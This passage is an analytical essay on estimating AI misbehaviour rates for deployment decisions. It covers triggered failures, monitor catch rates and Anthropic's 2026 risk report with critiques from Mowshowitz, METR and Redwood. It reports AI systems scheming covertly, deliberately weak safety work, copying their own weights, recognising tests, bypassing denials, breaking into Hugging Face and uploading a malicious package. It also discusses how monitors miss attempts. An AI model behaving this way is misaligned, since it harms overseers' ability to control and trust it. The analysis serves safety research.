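The predictive heads did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. Li and colleagues forced all the heads in the parenthesis models to spread their attention evenly. Models with one type of hierarchical head then followed the nesting rule less often, as expected, but models with another type followed it more often. Those heads had been reducing the behaviour that their presence predicted. In the question task, removing the predictive heads changed almost nothing. A signal can therefore predict conduct on unfamiliar inputs without causing it, so it may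 still be a useful predictor even if steering with it fails.

The parenthesis experiment also casts doubt on causal tests that use only familiar data. Evening out the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). A safety researcher who disabled a mechanism and saw no change on the usual tests could therefore be wrong to conclude that it is irrelevant in deployment.

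The analogy with safety is close because the rules "never help with an attack" and "never help with an attack that looks like a test" can also agree on every test and differ in deployment. But unlike a developer, Li and colleagues knew both rules in advance, could build inputs that separate them, and could check how hundreds of models behaved on those inputs. Their evidence is a correlation across models, which predicts which rule a small model will tend to follow, not a failure rate of 1% or 0.01%. They acknowledge that single attention heads may matter less in larger models, and that useful patterns are harder to find when nobody knows the rival rules.

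Results on full-sized models are less encouraging so far, since tools that read activations did not improve predictions in the CHIVE experiments. The inoculated GPT-4.1 models in *Conditional misalignment*, which differed only in their random seed, would test Li and colleagues' approach more realistically. Researchers with access to the weights of such models could check whether activations recorded without a system prompt predict which models will fail under certain prompts.

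## Choosing the target for the decision at hand

Developers predict a model's unsafe conduct to decide whether to release it, which tasks to give it and how closely to supervise it. Whether they need the average rate, the worst case or the rate in particular contexts depends on how much harm a failure would do, whether anyone could undo it and who chooses the inputs.

### From a rate to a decision

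When failures are frequent and someone can repair them, the expected damage is

damage = N · A · c

Here N is the number of uses, A is the average rate and c is the cost of one failure. If a company handles a million inputs a month and each failure costs it $50 in refunds and staff time, the uneven and flat models each cause 160 failures and $8,000 of damage a month, so the company has no reason to prefer either based on total damage.

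That changes if failures cost more in some contexts than in others. Suppose a failure costs $1,000 in coding and $10 anywhere else. The uneven model then causes about $100,600 of damage a month and the flat model about $3,200. The company should add up w(k) · C(k) · c(k) over its contexts, which weights each context by its cost per failure as well as its share of traffic.

Some kinds of harm, such as the theft of a model's weights, are irreversible, so the quantity to predict is the chance of even one case. If a developer accepts a chance δ of any such case in N random uses, the average rate has to be below about δ/N. For a 1% chance over a million uses, that is one in 100 million. Both invented models have average rates 16,000 times this limit, so the developer should reject both or make the harmful action impossible.

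The limit is still based on the average because the inputs arrive at random. When an attacker chooses the inputs, the worst case is the right target. If the company closes an attacker's account after 100 attempts, an attacker who knows the trigger will almost certainly get a failure from the uneven model, but has only a 1.6% chance of getting one from the flat model.

The context rate matters for deciding where to permit a model. Suppose a coding task is worth $5 to the company and a failure costs $1,000. Permitting the model pays only if its failure rate on coding is below 0.5%. The flat model's rate is 0.016%, so it qualifies, but the uneven model's is 1%. A company that looked only at the uneven model's average would permit it anyway. Human review that caught 80% of its coding failures in time would cut the expected loss from $10 a task to $2, so the company could still use the model for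 coding if review cost less than $3 a task.

In chat the uneven model is the better choice, with a rate of 0.001% against the other model's 0.016%. Its rate would be only about 0.006% even if the chat service could not keep trigger inputs out. Knowing where failures occur matters most when they are concentrated, because they are then the easiest to avoid and would otherwise do the most damage.

### A default when nobody has named the decision

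Testers often have to report on a model before anyone knows who will use it or for what.

Testers can measure the average rate on a sample of traffic and check it again after release. It also counts every failure in proportion to how often it happens. But it can obscure failures concentrated in a few inputs. Inputs with the trigger make up one in 10,000 of the uneven model's inputs and nearly a third of its failures, so the people who send them face a far higher risk than the average. Weighting failures by the harm they cause helps with contexts that someone has identified and assessed, but not with a trigger nobody has found.

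A good worst-case result is the strongest guarantee, because it holds for every mix of traffic and every attacker. But every current model may fail a strict worst-case limit, in which case the limit can't help anyone choose between them. Software that samples from all possible tokens gives every output some probability, and with enough samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to most of the requests that Angell and colleagues tried.

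The worst case becomes a more workable target if S is restricted to inputs that an attacker could realistically find. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 takes roughly this approach to chemical and biological weapons. The company searches for widely available universal jailbreaks, which get round a model's safeguards on many questions, pays outsiders to find weaknesses, and fixes the jailbreaks it learns about. This works less well if the danger comes from the model's own aims, because there is no attacker whose time and money would limit the search. In that case, a developer can limit what the model is able to do. For example, a model with no access to its own weights can't leak them on any input, although this guarantee depends on the access controls.

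Rates for particular contexts suit the way companies deploy models, because permissions, tools and supervision differ between products. But the list of contexts is never complete. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can put a model in every possible environment, and treats all its measurements as proxies. A company can let a model run without human review only in contexts it has tested, and require review everywhere else until it has accumulated enough runs. This works well for contexts the company can recognise from outside, such as a new tool or a new kind of customer, but fails when the dangerous context is an unfamiliar combination of words inside an approved product.

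Predicting a separate rate for each context therefore seems the best default for a company that controls how its model is used, along with a separate limit on irreversible actions. An outsider comparing several companies' models has less control over their use and may have to settle for an average rate over a published mix of contexts.

OpenAI collects evidence on the average rate, the worst case and particular contexts. Its fixed tests measure conduct in chosen situations, such as whether an agent bypasses an explicit denial or carries out an unauthorised request from another agent. Observing real use provides evidence about the average rate. OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for misconduct, which provides evidence about the worst case, though a search that finds no failures doesn't show that there are none.

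OpenAI also found that models that often reasoned about the test itself, which the company calls metagaming, respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. But models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in production. If that holds generally, a company can use such a test to help choose between two models, but not to determine whether either stays below a ceiling such as 0.5%.

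### Three kinds of misalignment in one formula

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 is a detailed public attempt to combine these kinds of evidence. Its section on misalignment covers Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. Anthropic's concern is that a model with powerful access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions and so make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic considers eight ways this could happen, including deliberately weak safety research, hidden flaws in code and a model copying its own weights to outside computers.

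Anthropic calls a single computation misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic sets for its models. This includes scheming inside the network even if the output looks harmless, whereas p(x) counts only outputs. A model could therefore have a high rate of misaligned computation and a misbehaviour probability near zero.

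Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a long commentary, sets out the remaining definitions. Misalignment is *pervasive* if it occurs over a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it, and *context-dependent* if it needs conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. It is *known* if there is reason to think it probably exists, and *severe* if it could contribute to one of the eight pathways. In simplified notation, the formula is

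R = R(known) + R(unknown pervasive) + R(unknown context-dependent)

and each term is a product:

R(i) = P(i) · H(i) · U(i)

P is the probability that misalignment of that type occurs, H is the expected harm if it does, and U is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic considers misalignment that someone engineers on purpose, and harm through other pathways, separately. It rates the factors in words:

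| Type of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Fraction not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Rated together with harm: low | Rated together with probability: low | Low |

Anthropic bases its assessment of known misalignment on the cases it has seen. It judges that its models misbehaved in trying to do well at their tasks, and it has found no evidence of covert misalignment. But it acknowledges that deliberately weak work is hard to detect, and it had not reviewed the transcripts of the AISI incident when it published.

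Anthropic gives four arguments against unknown pervasive misalignment. First, earlier models trained in similar ways showed none. Second, Anthropic has produced pervasive misalignment only with training designed to cause it, and the results were easy to spot. It became less confident of this second argument after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Third, it thinks it highly unlikely that a model would start to misbehave in deployment without having done so in training. Finally, such misalignment had many opportunities to appear during its alignment assessment.

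Anthropic makes the same arguments about context-dependent misalignment, but with less confidence. It also doubts that current models can get right the many steps needed to cause a catastrophe through any of the eight pathways.

A thousand clean runs are strong evidence against misalignment that shows up in 1% of runs but almost no evidence against misalignment that shows up in one run in a million, so the confidence in ruling out each has to differ. The context-dependent term therefore has to rest on the model's limited ability and on safeguards.

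### How much the safeguards can carry

Anthropic expects safeguards to work because a model set on causing harm would probably try more than once, and many attempts would take place where monitors are watching, so at least one monitor would notice and staff would respond. If a monitor has a 20% chance of catching each attempt, ten independent attempts all go undetected only 11% of the time. If the attempts share a blind spot, they may all go undetected up to 80% of the time. Repetition also offers no protection if the first success is irreversible, so Anthropic treats irreversible harm separately. It argues that if a model copied out its weights or ran hidden copies of itself, it would probably be able to stop the model before the harm occurred. Mowshowitz finds this argument weak, particularly for copied weights.

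U also has to be a fraction of harm, which is easy to confuse with a fraction of incidents. Suppose nine incidents each cause 1 unit of damage and a tenth causes 91. A monitor that catches only the first nine catches 90% of incidents but misses 91% of the harm.

Mowshowitz accepts the formula as an accounting identity but doubts that anyone can measure its parts. The verbal ratings make the problem worse, because if "low" can mean anything from 1% to 10%, the product of two low factors can be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%.

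His more important objection concerns the line between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment. The context could be that the model is confident nobody is testing it, or that it has enough power to gain a lot by misbehaving. Such misalignment may be rare and still be as dangerous as the pervasive kind. The decision rules support him, because a trigger that gives the model an opportunity to do lasting damage leads to much more harm than an equally frequent trigger that occurs at random and does average damage. Anthropic's argument from ability is a partial answer, but it will weaken as models improve.

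Mowshowitz also questions whether the monitors would notice. Anthropic learned of the break-ins that occurred during its cybersecurity tests only through a large retrospective review, prompted by events at OpenAI. These incidents are indirect evidence because they happened during evaluations, while the argument from repeated attempts mainly concerns internal use. They still show that the company's staff could overlook serious conduct for some time.

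### Where internal signals enter the argument

Much of the August argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without leaving evidence. If they did, the absence of observed misalignment would mean little. According to Mowshowitz, the evidence is that the models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising actions and misbehaving selectively. But most of this evidence comes from evaluations, and a model that could hide its abilities might hide them there too. He finds some reassurance in results from the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. The internal signals therefore support trust in the behavioural tests, but they do not provide a value for P or a misbehaviour rate.

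Anthropic lists four ways the assessment could be wrong. Models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, their abilities or inclinations may change suddenly with scale, they may recognise tests more often, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Better internal signals could help with at least covert capabilities and test recognition. For context-dependent misalignment, someone would also have to find the right context.

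The February report on Claude Opus 4.6 had a different structure. It mainly assessed whether the model had dangerous coherent goals that it pursued across a wide range of ordinary use. The argument had four parts: what to expect from earlier models and from training, the alignment assessment, the model's inability to undermine that assessment, and its limited ability to reason opaquely and to act on its own. Under the third part, Anthropic listed "exploratory interpretability investigations" as one of seven kinds of evidence. No main claim was devoted to context-dependent misalignment. Anthropic discussed it within the alignment assessment and again among the safeguards, and the April update on Claude Mythos Preview also covered it among the safeguards.

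According to the February report, Anthropic would consider serious sabotage very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed everything closely, but highly plausible if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with little oversight. The same model could fit either description, depending on how a company used it.

The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the rating rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August. Anthropic reasoned that the claims about natural misalignment pointed to a very low risk, but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. The February threat also included models that did damage inadvertently or through innocent mistakes. The August analysis excludes honest mistakes, and Mowshowitz objects that most of the trouble at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack was incidental harm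 of a similar sort. Because Anthropic counted a narrower range of behaviour in August and covered newer models, the change in rating does not measure how much the risk grew.

### An outside review

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the August analysis. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR questioned Anthropic's methodology but agreed that the risk is low. These judgements are compatible, because a reader can reject the steps of an argument and still accept its conclusion for other reasons, for example because current models seem too unreliable to carry out a long sabotage plan.

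In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight and say it was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They were engaged before Anthropic announced new terms for independent evaluators and did not have the access those terms describe. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during the publication process.

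A review of this kind can find gaps in an argument, but it can't show whether the monitors catch 20% or 90% of attempts, which determines how large U is. METR's agreement is therefore not a second measurement of the risk. For its earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received an unredacted version of the report and other material, and it reviewed two successive versions.

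Outside reviewers could make the U term more convincing by running planted attempts through the monitors and counting the misses. As with planted triggers, about 60 attempts without a miss would put the miss rate for that type of attempt below 5%. To cover context-dependent misalignment, the reviewers would need to plant attempts in many contexts, because a perfect record in a single coding product would be weak evidence of how well the monitors work elsewhere.

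### What developers can rely on internal tools for

The August argument may already need revising for newer models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results make clean written reasoning weaker evidence that a model isn't hiding misconduct. They don't show that either model misbehaves covertly, but Anthropic can't assume that its August claim about covert capabilities holds for Mythos 5.2.

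Lindsey's statement of 3 December 2026 says that Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to aim mainly at fully explaining how neural networks work, has shifted toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This particularly includes monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Tools that translate activations into text are now good enough to be the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

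That makes them a second line of defense, and their value depends on how much their errors overlap with those of the first. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning misses 20% of harmful runs, and an internal monitor catches half of all harmful runs. Together they miss 10% if the internal monitor catches half of the runs that the first one missed, but still 20% if it catches only runs that the first one also caught. A developer who wants to claim that internal monitoring lowers U should therefore report its catch rate on the runs that the text monitor missed, because a good AUROC on all runs doesn't show how many of those it catches.

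The investigations Lindsey describes instead try to explain why a model behaved as it did in a past incident, so that the company can predict where the same thing will happen again. An internal description may suggest a cause, such as the model's mistaken idea of what it was permitted to do, which testers can then vary in new runs. Those runs can help estimate the rate of unsafe conduct in particular contexts, even if the description is only a hypothesis.

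### Whether internal evidence can convince anyone

Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that an internal signal of serious misalignment in a model whose conduct looked normal would be unlikely to persuade the people who decide whether to withdraw the model. Its example is a hypothetical tool that honestly predicts the consequences of a model's actions. The tool predicts that an action would have very bad results that are unlikely to be an accident, but nobody can understand how, even after an explanation. Redwood expects that decision-makers would not take costly measures because of this prediction, however well the tool had performed in experiments. It expects the same if a deception probe fired more strongly whenever researchers offered the model a fake chance to escape.

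The argument concerns what people will believe rather than whether the signal is accurate. Internal tools could still help researchers find an input on which the model behaves badly in a way anyone can understand, though Redwood cautions that a hard enough search might make any model look misaligned. Internal evidence could also support one interpretation of a bad action over another. If researchers read malign reasoning from the activations and that reasoning also predicted what the model did, Redwood thinks the combination might be convincing.

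The PyPI incident supports much of this. Anthropic published the transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package, and a reader can see without a probe that something went wrong. But the conduct still had to be interpreted. Mowshowitz lists, among other criticisms, a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, with no misaligned goals behind them, a position it later walked back. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better. Redwood also warns that even solid behavioural evidence may not be enough.

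A reasonable reply to Redwood is that some decisions need less convincing evidence than others. Suppose hidden misalignment would cause an expected loss of $1 billion. Extra review costs $1 million and would prevent half the loss, so it pays if the probability of hidden misalignment is above 0.2%. Withdrawing the model costs $100 million and would prevent all of the loss, so on its own it pays only if the probability is above 10%. If the probability starts at 0.1% and an internal alarm is 20 times as likely in a misaligned model as in an aligned one, the alarm raises the probability to about 2%. That justifies the extra review and a targeted search for bad conduct, but not withdrawal.

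Researchers can measure the likelihood ratio of 20, like the detection rate for hidden triggers, only on misalignment they already know about. Readable descriptions of activations don't solve this problem, and since some of their details are invented, a vivid one might persuade people more than the past accuracy of such descriptions warrants.

A company could also commit in advance to act on an internal alarm. Redwood Research suggests well-enforced commitments, perhaps even a binding contract between people who are more and less worried about misalignment. Agreeing on the threshold beforehand would avoid an argument about the evidence when the company has the most to lose by acting on it. But such commitments would be hard to enforce. Mowshowitz expects that if a leading laboratory's model crossed one of its risk thresholds in a way that seemed harmless, the laboratory would change the threshold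 or find another way to ignore the result. An alarm from a model's internals would be especially easy to dismiss, because there would be no bad conduct to point to.
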